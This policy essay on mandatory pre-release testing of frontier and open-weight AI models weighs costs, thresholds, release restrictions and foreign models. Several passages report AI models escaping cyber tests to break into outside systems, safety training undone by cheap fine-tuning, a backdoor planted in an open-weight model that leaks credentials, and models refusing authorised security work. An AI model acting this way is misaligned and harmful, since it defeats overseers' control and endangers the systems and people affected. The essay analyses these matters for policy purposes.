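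The body would resemble FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under federal oversight. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. It would test for cyber, biological and other serious dangers, update its tests perhaps every quarter, and eventually write secret tests of its own. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States.

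Hassabis would have developers share models "up to 30 days" before release, whereas Fortune (2026) reported a period of at least 30 days. A small company needs to know which applies, because the first caps its delay at 30 days and the second makes 30 days the minimum. Hassabis also expects industry to pay most of the cost but does not specify how companies would divide it. An equal split would hardly hurt Google but would be very expensive for the near-frontier company. Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, and others praised his proposal, according to Peers in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*.

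The companies' own papers, all from June, differ in whom they would cover:

| Proposal | Who is covered | Outside check | The near-frontier company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developers above the compute threshold and a revenue or spending threshold | Regular review by an independent evaluator | Exempt |
| OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) | The most capable models | Government evaluation before release, with no power to block it | Covered if its model counts as one of the most capable |
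| Google | Models above 10^26 FLOP at first, then models with dangerous abilities | Annual audits of procedures, and possibly audits of the models later | Exempt at first, perhaps covered later |

OpenAI would add yearly audits for large developers, and wants to avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups, researchers and firms that build on others' models. It would also set thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, sparing developers a full test after every small update. Google's later standard would depend on whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is an absolute trigger, while Hassabis's regularly updated benchmarks are closer to a relative one.

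In July, Anthropic called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities. But its June framework would exempt a small company no matter how capable its model was. The two positions are consistent only if small companies cannot build sufficiently capable models, which becomes less likely each year as training costs fall.

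Anthropic's draft bill may not settle this question soon. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early draft based on the framework. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the company has since agreed to revise the bill after safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

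### Fine-tuned models and their makers

None of these thresholds settles what testing the contract start-up must do, because it did not train most of its model. If the law counted all the computing that ever went into a model, every small change to a model above the threshold would create another covered model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) counted over 160,000 altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 38,000 of Mistral's models. Testing each version once at $100,000 would cost about $34 billion.

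The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use the amount of extra training to decide who is responsible. A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The one-third figure is a guide to whether the model has changed significantly. The Commission then expected few modifications to reach it.

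A third of the compute used to train the start-up's base model is 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The start-up's fine-tuning used 2,000 times less, so it would not take on a provider's duties. That is sensible for a model that drafts contracts, but a third of the original compute is a poor measure of danger. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars for computing. At the prices above, a million dollars buys 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a tenth of what the start-up's base model took to train. This is below the one-third threshold, so an attacker who spent that much could make a more dangerous version of the model without becoming its provider.

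The test of the original model therefore has to cover the changes that others are likely to make. If the evaluator has removed the refusals and spent a million dollars trying to add dangerous abilities, the result is good evidence about a version that the start-up fine-tuned on contracts for less than $2,000, and the start-up should be able to rely on it. Fine-tuning on contracts might accidentally weaken the refusals, but the evaluator already assumed that they were gone.

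Some altered versions go beyond what the original test covered. A security firm might train the same model on a large private collection of software exploits, or a biology company might use laboratory records that no evaluator had. These companies should at least screen the new model for the relevant danger, though they would not need to repeat the other tests. The same applies to anyone who merges two models, which can take almost no training compute. The law should also add up successive changes, because ten rounds of training that each use a tenth of the original compute would double the total, even though each round is well below a third of the original.

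Exempting a start-up that builds on an existing model works only if somebody has tested the original model properly. If nobody has, the start-up has no result to rely on, and making it pay for the missing test would defeat the purpose of the exemption. A public institute could test the most widely used open-weight models once and publish the results for everyone who builds on them.

### The jump at a threshold

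Any threshold creates a sudden jump in burden. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, a developer that used 9.9 × 10^24 in training might have no duties, while one that used 1.01 × 10^25 would have to complete a full test, produce a safety report and keep records for years. AI Frontiers calls this a "regulatory cliff" and argues that it is worse for open-weight developers, who can't control how others use their models and may face uncertain liability once they cross the threshold. The article still accepts that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get third-party evaluations before release. Stanciuc similarly argues that a large company could easily meet OpenAI's proposed federal rules, but a smaller one would need a new department to do so.

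Companies try to avoid such jumps. Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, and the economists Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen showed in 2016 that unusually many French firms stay just below that size. An AI developer could likewise stop training just short of the threshold. A model trained with 2% less compute would be almost as capable, so the regulator would lose a test without any gain in safety.

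A law can make the jump smaller by adding duties in steps. Developers above a low threshold might only have to run the automated screen and report the result. A flagged model would need an outside test, but only for the danger the screen found. The law could require yearly company audits and detailed public reports only from large developers. The near-frontier company would then pay for a test of its model without having to build a compliance department like OpenAI's.

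A grace period, another common way to phase in a law, suits some duties better than others. A company that has just crossed a revenue threshold could reasonably get a year to prepare for its first audit, but it should not get a year to test an open-weight model, because the weights would already be circulating by the time it was tested.

The price can also rise gradually. Suppose that developers paid for the test up to a limit of 1% of their training budget, and a fund paid the rest. For a $2 million test, the bill would divide like this:

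| Training budget | Developer pays | Fund pays |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $50,000 | $1.95 million |
| $20 million | $200,000 | $1.8 million |
| $100 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $200 million or more | $2 million | Nothing |

This scaled fee has no sudden jump, and every developer has to meet the same safety standard. But a developer who has reached the limit no longer cares what the evaluator charges, so the fund would have to agree on prices in advance. Developers would also have a reason to understate their budgets. Ten tests a year for companies with $20 million budgets would cost the fund $18 million, nearly twice CAISI's budget for fiscal 2026.

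Large developers could supply the money through a levy. If companies paid into a $50 million annual fund in proportion to their AI revenue, and the industry earned $100 billion a year, the near-frontier company would owe $10,000 a year. Anthropic supports pooled or government funding for evaluators, mainly to keep them independent of any one developer. A fund that relied on a few rich companies would need safeguards against their influence over what it tested.

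### Free tests, shared tests and recognition abroad

**Free public testing** removes the fee. A government institute could test the near-frontier company's model at no charge, using classified knowledge that no start-up could buy. The university would rarely need this, and the start-up could rely on the institute's results for its base model. The usual problem is a queue, because an institute with limited staff will start with the largest companies' models, and a small company may run out of money while it waits.

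OpenAI proposes a fixed deadline for federal evaluations, after which a developer could release its model without penalty. This would protect small companies from endless delay, but if the institute were underfunded, it would also let models through untested, and the harm would be greatest for open weights. A legislature could reduce that harm by guaranteeing the institute's funding and reserving some places for small developers, or by requiring every model to go through at least the automated screen before release, even if the deadline had passed.

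**Shared test suites** lower the cost of each test. One body maintains the questions, simulated networks and scoring software, so developers don't each have to build their own. The university could run the public part in an afternoon, and the near-frontier company could use it to find problems months before its official test. The main weakness is that developers can train on public questions, or train a model to fail them. The most informative biology questions may also be too dangerous to publish.

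The body could solve much of this by publishing practice tests and keeping the official ones on its own computers, where developers would submit their models for scoring. Submitting a model is easier for an open-weight developer, which plans to release its weights anyway, than for a company that keeps them secret. Frequent updates would keep the tests useful, but a small team that had prepared for the spring version might not be ready for the summer one. The body could let developers finish under the version in force when they registered, unless it had found a serious fault in that version.

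**Countries could accept each other's test results**, which would save developers from paying for the same test repeatedly. If three countries each required a $100,000 test, this would cut the near-frontier company's bill from $300,000 to $100,000. The university and the start-up would gain little, since they should not need a full test in any country. Google wants models that pass in the United States to count automatically as verified in partner countries, and OpenAI wants common standards so that an audit done in one jurisdiction counts in others.

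Automatic recognition would let developers choose the most lenient tester in the group, and one careless institute could clear a model for every member. Countries could limit this by recognising only tests that meet a shared minimum for access, elicitation and reporting, and by keeping the right to run a further test over a specific concern, such as safeguards that work poorly in their language. They could also share the test evidence and let each country apply its own pass mark, so that the developer would still pay for that test only once.

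## Would required testing restrict open release?

Most open-weight models would pass a test for dangerous abilities because they don't have any serious ones, so the dispute is about the few that do. A company with a closed model can restrict a dangerous ability with filters and account checks and still sell access to the rest of the model, but someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without those controls. An open model could therefore fail a test that an equally capable closed model passes.

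In its 2024 proposal for third-party testing, Anthropic wrote that if it discovered a serious misuse of its own model, it could block the relevant requests or let only identified customers fine-tune the model. It said a developer who wanted to publish the weights of an equally capable model would have to train the model to refuse such requests and to resist fine-tuning on data meant to bring the misuse back. Anthropic expected this to be very costly but considered it necessary.

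The strongest argument that testing would restrict open release builds on that condition:

1. A model with a dangerous ability passes only if its safeguards stop people from using that ability.
2. Anyone with the weights can alter the safeguards, and no known safeguard reliably survives this.
3. Every open-weight model with a dangerous ability therefore fails.
4. Nobody may release a model that fails.

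If all of this is true, the testing requirement would ban open release of any model above a certain level of danger, however careful its developer was. How much the ban would matter depends on where that level is.

### How many models have a dangerous ability?

OpenAI's gpt-oss passed its worst-case test in 2025 even though its refusals were easy to remove, because the altered model still did not reach the company's High threshold. A weak model can therefore pass without durable safeguards. In 2024, Anthropic believed that the vast majority of AI systems at the time, and perhaps all of them, were safe to publish, but it treated the danger of more capable models as an open question.

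Companies have set different thresholds for treating a model as dangerous. Özcan and colleagues compare two models from 2025. Anthropic flagged a potentially high risk that its closed model Opus 4 could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, so R1 may well have been safe to publish, but a regulator as cautious as Anthropic would have wanted to examine it closely.

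The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that open models should not be treated as a weapons threat because attackers also need practical skill, laboratories, equipment and materials. The Boston trial, in which AI gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory, fits this view. Hacking doesn't have these physical obstacles. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal cyber test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The argument for a ban is therefore more pressing for hacking, where open-weight models are only months behind closed ones.

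A fixed danger line would also catch more models over time. Suppose closed models cross the line today, and open-weight models follow four months later. From then on, open-weight developers couldn't publish anything better, while closed models kept improving. After another year, the best lawful open-weight model would be 16 months behind. AI Frontiers objects to this outcome because businesses and public agencies would have to rent the most capable systems from a handful of companies. Better defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, could justify raising the line, but a legislature can't count on them improving as fast as the models.

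### Do the safeguards always come off?

Durable safeguards have worked only in small models and against limited attacks, so the second step of the argument is sound for now. But it applies to deliberate misuse, and some tests are for accidents. Most people who download a model for ordinary work have no reason to remove its safeguards, so a safeguard against accidents is useful even if an attacker could remove it.

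*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a cyber test and altered an outside company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, sees no reason to test that version less strictly. If it behaved the same way, Meta could correct the fault and submit the model again, so required testing would improve the release without preventing it.

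MacCarthy also points out that people can remove the safeguards of closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, on ten harmful examples undermined its safety training. This was done through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and cost less than $0.20. But a company that runs such a service can inspect the examples, close the account or stop offering fine-tuning, while the publisher of an open-weight model can do none of these things. The experiment supports testing closed models after fine-tuning more than it supports treating the two kinds of release as equally risky.

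### Must a failed model stay unpublished?

MacCarthy thinks a mandatory review would be effective only if the government bans models that fail. Several other proposals would require a test without giving the evaluator, or even the government, a general power to stop the release. The think tank Third Way, for example, wants mandatory vetting but says its goal is not a standing government veto.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, comes closer to a veto. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment.

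| Proposal | What happens after a bad result | Could the developer still publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Frontiers | The developer shares the findings and documents its decision | Yes |
| OpenAI's June framework | The government evaluator has no power to block the model | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The Commerce Department may ask a federal judge to halt the model | Yes, unless the judge agrees |
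| American AI Security Act | The developer generally has to follow the NSA's recommendations | Only if it can meet them |
| MacCarthy | The government bans the model | No |

A closed model's developer could easily follow an NSA recommendation to add a filter. But users of an open-weight model can leave the filter out, so the agency might have nothing useful to recommend except keeping the weights private. The bill would also allow deployment if the government missed its deadline. As with OpenAI's proposed time limit, a developer could then release an open-weight model before anyone had finished testing it.

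According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft bill would allow a model to be stopped only if the risk is foreseeable and near-term, and involves more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The "near-term" requirement suits closed models better than open ones, because altering a model becomes cheaper over time and a judge might find no near-term risk in an open model that becomes dangerous a few years later. The draft would therefore block fewer open releases than Anthropic's 2024 condition suggests.

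None of these rules is settled. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have also sought to let the federal government block unsafe models. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but it is still unclear what they will do about AI, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Bills that Congress has not passed by then will lapse.

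Even without a veto, a bad test result could discourage publication. A developer who released a model after an outside evaluator warned of a specific danger would find it harder to claim later that the harm was unforeseeable. Mishcon de Reya notes that no precedent yet settles whether publishing a model that enables a large attack is negligent.

A legislature that wants to stop dangerous releases has options short of permanent refusal, such as delaying publication. If a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, its developer could give software makers early access so that they can repair their products before the weights are released. Anthropic suggested in 2024 that AI developers experiment with disclosure procedures like those that security researchers use for newly discovered flaws. Delay helps less with biological risks, where a countermeasure may take years. It also needs a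 stated end, such as a date or a list of repairs, so that the developer can plan around it.

The developer could also remove the dangerous ability. A model for drafting contracts loses little if it knows no virology. But the training data has to be filtered before training, so a developer who first learns of the problem from the final test would have to train the model again. For a company whose training run cost $10 million, retraining would cost much more than the test. Storing the dangerous knowledge in detachable modules could avoid retraining, if this works in large models. Neither method helps much with hacking, because a model that can't find flaws in code is also a worse programming assistant.

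A third option is **access for vetted users**, which keeps some of the benefits of open release but brings problems of its own.

### The 2024 federal report

The US government considered restrictions on open weights two years before the current dispute. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked the Commerce Department for advice, and the department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, received 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence was too weak to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. The agency wanted significant evidence of risk before any restrictions, because they would substantially burden developers and users of open models.

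NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence, judge it against risk thresholds set in advance, and act if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. It wanted some closed models audited, because their abilities give early warning of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. The agency called the time before open-weight models catch up the "policymaking runway". It also recognised that the evidence to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had released the dangerous model.

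Testing before release would address that weakness. But open-weight models now trail closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI, which is too little time for Congress to debate and pass a law. A legislature that waits for a closed model to show a dangerous ability would probably act too late, so it has to decide beforehand what happens when a model fails a test.

### The July 2026 dispute

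By July 2026, US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Two days later, a group of companies published a letter defending open weights. Microsoft organised the letter, which had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend, although both sell mostly closed models.

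The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), takes no position on mandatory testing before release and is less absolute than the dispute around it suggests. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They oppose a ban and warn against "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas. They also want public investment in shared evaluation frameworks. Their call for targeted legal frameworks instead of sweeping restrictions applies only to distillation, though Slater applied it to the risks of open weights in general.

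The signatories also argue that openness may make AI safer, because many researchers can examine a published model, find weaknesses and build safeguards. Their main support for this is a comparison with open-source software. But unlike source code, which a programmer can read, weights are billions of numbers whose effects are hard to predict. In October, Microsoft and Nvidia, two of the letter's leading signatories, published guidance on the risks of open-weight models. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports their warning that behavioural testing, however extensive, can establish only how a downloaded model behaves, not what it is. The same article describes how the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in an open-weight Qwen model. When triggered, the backdoor caused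 the model to reveal a project's login credentials.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied to the letter within days. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good, and said Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models. He wrote that barring American businesses from using them would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

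Amodei disagreed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He wants each model tested before release to settle such questions. But if the test includes Anthropic's 2024 condition that safeguards must survive fine-tuning, any open-weight model with a dangerous ability would very likely fail with current methods. Anthropic can sincerely oppose a blanket ban on open weights while supporting a rule that would keep the most capable ones unpublished. Amodei's proposed solution is better safeguards, including the modular training that Anthropic helped develop.

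### Protectionism and regulatory capture

One concern is regulatory capture, in which companies shape a rule to serve themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics say that scrutiny of open-weight models could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for rivals to release models. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that American companies' calls to slow down AI development came at a suspicious time, just as cheaper Chinese models were undercutting them, though she also believes their safety concerns are genuine. In the same article, Max von Thun warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

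Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) considers the more plausible case against open weights to be that a state-backed rival may be giving away products below cost to damage an American industry. If that trade concern is the real complaint, a safety test is the wrong remedy, because it cannot show whether a price is fair. A rule can still be sound even if a company supports it partly for commercial reasons. A Just Security article accuses Anthropic of seeking to eliminate its open competitors indirectly, yet calls the company's proposal to test all sufficiently capable models the right solution.

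Anthropic says less capable models should be exempt from required testing. In 2024 it also argued that independent testers would reduce the risk of regulatory capture, and that Anthropic itself lacked the legitimacy to decide what others may publish. Mishcon de Reya thinks exempting models by capability is the right approach but does not want AI companies to set the threshold alone. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese open-weight models were not a reason to oppose openness, and called for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly.

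Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests every six months and public reports on the findings, while OpenAI endorsed a later version without those requirements. Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that both companies' chief executives were still calling for stricter rules on 30 November.

The defenders of open weights have commercial interests of their own. The State of AI points out that Nvidia would sell more chips if thousands of companies ran their own models than if they all bought access from five providers. The signatories also include the chipmakers AMD and Intel, and cloud companies such as Amazon, CoreWeave and Together AI. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that open-weight models made by US companies were exempt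 from the voluntary federal review. MacCarthy believes that a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association helped win that exemption.

A law's design is better evidence of regulatory capture than its supporters' motives. A rule would deserve suspicion if it singled out open-weight models regardless of their abilities, or let established companies set the pass mark. The Atlantic Council cites the principle of technology neutrality, which requires the law to treat different technologies even-handedly. Using the same test for open and closed models formally satisfies that principle. More open-weight models would fail the test, but only because of the risk that remains after release.

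### Would the result soon be out of date?

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the federal exemption in *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Once a developer publishes weights, other people fine-tune them, compress them and connect them to tools. He argues that a federal test of the original could be obsolete within days and would give users false confidence. He also believes mandatory tests would push the government towards licensing models and favour companies that can afford months of legal work.

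This objection is strong against testing a model with its refusals in place, but weaker against a worst-case test. A new altered version would change the conclusion of a worst-case test only if its maker had more skill, money or data than the evaluator assumed. Attack methods do improve, but usually not within a few days. Scaled fees, deadlines and public testing could reduce the advantage of large firms without exempting dangerous models.

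Oktenli wants the government to encourage open-weight developers to publish repeatable evaluations and digital fingerprints of their models. He also thinks high-risk systems in use should face testing that covers their tools, permissions and network access. Microsoft and Nvidia likewise advise organisations that run open-weight models to supply the controls that a closed provider would otherwise handle. This makes sense for a hospital or a bank, which has reason to secure its own system. But an attacker will not submit a system for testing, so controls on legitimate users can't replace a test of what the published weights make possible.

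### What a restriction would cost

If the law blocked only models above the danger threshold, the loss would be the extra value those models offer over the ones developers could still publish.

**Independent researchers** would lose access to the models whose risks matter most. They can now modify open-weight models and study them without a company's permission. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research. Much of the work on durable safeguards uses small models, which would pass the required tests, but researchers need larger models to find out whether the results apply to them too.

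**Competition** benefits from open release because any company with servers can host an open-weight model. The Manhattan Institute argues that rivalry between these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. By April 2026, Chinese AI companies handled more than 45% of weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. A Brookings article calls policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest threat to the country's lead in AI. A test that stopped a few models would do much less harm than a general restriction, but those few might be the only open models able to compete with the best closed ones.

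**Privacy and national control** are two reasons to use open-weight models. Some users, such as Mishcon de Reya, can't send some of their data to an outside company. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors used for AI. For many other countries, downloading a trained model is one of the few ways to run advanced AI without depending on a foreign service.

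Gomes also argues that restrictions without supervised alternatives push people towards channels that nobody monitors. His evidence includes smuggled AI chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples involve products that already existed. If a developer never publishes a model's weights, people can get them only through theft or a leak, so his argument is weaker against a test before release than against a ban on models already in circulation.

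Defence against hacking is the most concrete example. While Hugging Face was investigating the July attack, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked its team's requests for help. The company finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model it ran on its own servers. Mishcon de Reya reports that commercial models also regularly refuse authorised security work, even with a client's written permission. If a testing law had kept models like GLM-5.2 unpublished, Hugging Face would have needed another tool during the attack.

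No one knows whether GLM-5.2 would have failed such a test. Giving vetted defenders access to closed models that refuse fewer requests could meet the same need, but only if the defenders were approved before an emergency. Defenders in biology would probably lose less, because the people who develop countermeasures mostly work in known laboratories that a developer could vet in advance.

### Staged release

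Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, want the form of release to depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could download it through a verified-access programme, modelled on how medical databases such as the UK Biobank share sensitive records. Other researchers could use and study the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without receiving the weights.

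| Form of access | Can researchers alter the model? | Can users keep their data in-house? | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Only with the tools on offer | Usually not | A vetted user misuses the model |
| Verified download | Yes | Yes | Somebody leaks the weights |
| Public download | Yes | Yes | Anyone can misuse the model |

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people who hold the weights. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten recipients and 63% with 100. Meta's first Llama model leaked this way. Verified downloads therefore suit models whose publication would be undesirable but tolerable. For models that could cause a catastrophe, a sandbox is much safer, though most of the privacy benefit is lost.

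Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that developers running these programmes would need continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure, which a university group may not have. A public institute could host such a group's model and vet its users, much as a public tester could examine the model for free. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may not fit any safe open tier, so staged release reduces outright refusals but doesn't eliminate them.

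### The Manhattan Institute's exchange

In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute proposed a bargain that would use testing to increase open releases. Leading American AI companies would get the protection from antitrust law that they want so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent testing. The think tank wants American models to replace Chinese ones as the usual foundation for other developers' products.

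The exchange addresses a real problem, because start-ups can't plan around occasional releases that depend on a company's goodwill. It would also change developers' incentives during testing. A company that wants to publish a model hopes for a low score on dangerous abilities, but one that would rather keep selling access might welcome a high score as an excuse to withhold the weights. The evaluator would have to guard against developers exaggerating a model's dangers as well as hiding them. The antitrust protection also needs to be narrow, since cooperation among the leading companies could become the cartel that von Thun fears.

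Some small developers would gain and others would lose. The contract-drafting start-up would get a steady supply of tested models to build on, but a start-up that trains its own open-weight model would have to compete with free models from OpenAI or Google.

The models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to their developers' intellectual property. The institute believes that some models could meet all three conditions, but that the range may be narrow, and it could disappear. In an invented example, models that score above 160 on a capability index are too dangerous to publish, and the best Chinese open-weight model scores 150 and gains 15 points a year. After eight months, no American model could beat the Chinese one and still be safe to publish. The exchange would then work only if safeguards had become durable enough to make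 more capable models safe to publish, or if Chinese developers had to pass a similar test.

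## Can one country's testing reach models published elsewhere?

Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, opened its model Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable American models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). If American law had required a test before release, OpenAI or Meta would have had to wait for a result, but Moonshot could still have published from China.

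A government has very little time to test a model once its weights are published in another country. Kimi K3's weights fill about 1.4 terabytes if each parameter takes half a byte. A gigabit connection can download them in just over three hours, while even a light screening test takes days.

A national test still covers domestic models, but foreign releases can reduce its benefit. Suppose an American start-up's open-weight model fails the test, although it is no better at hacking than the foreign model Kimi K3. Kimi K3's release has raised the baseline against which the start-up model's marginal risk is measured, so keeping that model unpublished hurts the start-up but hardly hinders attackers, who can use Kimi K3 instead.

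### Where a government could still intervene

US officials accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denies. Just Security lists the measures they floated, including an emergency declaration to restrict dealings with Chinese models, a ban in government systems and warning letters from financial regulators. None of these would delete a copy that somebody has already downloaded. They work on the people and companies around the model:

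| Point of control | Whom it would reach | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Business users | Companies that obey the law | Criminals and foreign users |
| Cloud hosts | Customers of a hosted copy | People with their own hardware or a foreign host |
| Download sites | People who have not yet downloaded the model | People who already have it or use a foreign site |
| Public procurement | Government agencies and their suppliers | Everyone else |
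| Market access | The developer's local sales and all legal distributors | Foreign users and underground distributors |

A malicious user who runs a private copy on private hardware escapes all five.

A ban on business use would do little against attackers, as Anthropic has argued, but it could prevent some accidents, because businesses connect models to their own systems. When the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the model repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory after being told not to, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Procurement rules offer similar protection to government agencies. NIST reports that its testing centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration to help evaluate AI during federal purchasing.

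Cloud hosts matter most for the largest models. Holding 1.4 terabytes in memory takes at least ten of Nvidia's H200 processors. Few people own that much hardware, but many could rent it for about $25 an hour, at $2.50 per processor. A cloud company can easily stop offering Kimi K3 as a ready-made service, but it would struggle to notice a customer who rents bare machines and loads the weights onto them, unless the law made it inspect what customers run. Such inspections would drive away some of the users who chose open weights for privacy. Smaller models are harder to control through cloud hosts because they need fewer processors. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, which would fit on two H200s at half a byte each.

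Hugging Face, an American company, could remove Moonshot's page within minutes of an order, but it would also have to find the copies. The model's description page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, also appears on the site under another user's account, with instructions for running the model from there. A download site in China would not have to obey the order.

Anthropic would rather act before such models exist, by keeping advanced chips from China. In November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chip controls may slow Chinese developers, but they hinder harmless models as much as dangerous ones, and they also help Anthropic against its competitors.

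### Making market access depend on a test

Two articles from August 2026 propose using access to the American market to get foreign models tested. The one in Just Security would require all models, American or Chinese, to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control before entering the market. Regulators could withdraw a model if later tests found a flaw. The article calls it protectionism to treat Chinese open-weight models as too risky while trusting American ones.

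MacCarthy says a government might enforce such a rule by outlawing models that fail and applying the ban to download sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Dangerous models would then circulate only on underground markets, like those that sell stolen credit cards, which ordinary companies do not use.

The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that governments also ban guns and child sexual abuse material, although some people break those laws. The comparison holds for casual users, who may give up if they have to find an illegal copy and a willing host. It holds less well for determined groups, because one surviving copy of a model can supply everybody, while each confiscated gun reduces the supply. Tse and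 colleagues expect the danger from the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, whom a ban would hinder least. MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach offshore facilities and users, and he wants countries to cooperate to reach them.

The law would also need a rule for models that nobody submits. Moonshot might decide that American sales do not justify a $2 million test, especially as it may earn nothing from people who download the weights. If the law banned all untested models, it would outlaw thousands of harmless foreign ones. If it allowed every model until it failed a test, the government would have to find and test the dangerous ones itself, after publication. As a compromise, the law could ban an untested model only if it scored above a set level on a cheap screening test that anyone with the weights can run.

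MacCarthy argues that a market condition would give the United States bargaining power with China, and that exempting open-weight models from the federal review gives this power away. That power depends on how much Chinese developers earn from American customers. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign developers who place models on the EU market, and in August the Commission questioned Chinese companies, among others.

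### Start-ups that build on foreign models

Many American companies build products on Chinese open-weight models. Just Security reports that Microsoft and the other signatories of the July letter asked officials to let American developers keep using foreign open models that anyone can already download, subject to proportionate safeguards. If the contract-drafting start-up's base model failed a test, or nobody submitted it for testing, the start-up would have to rebuild its product on another model.

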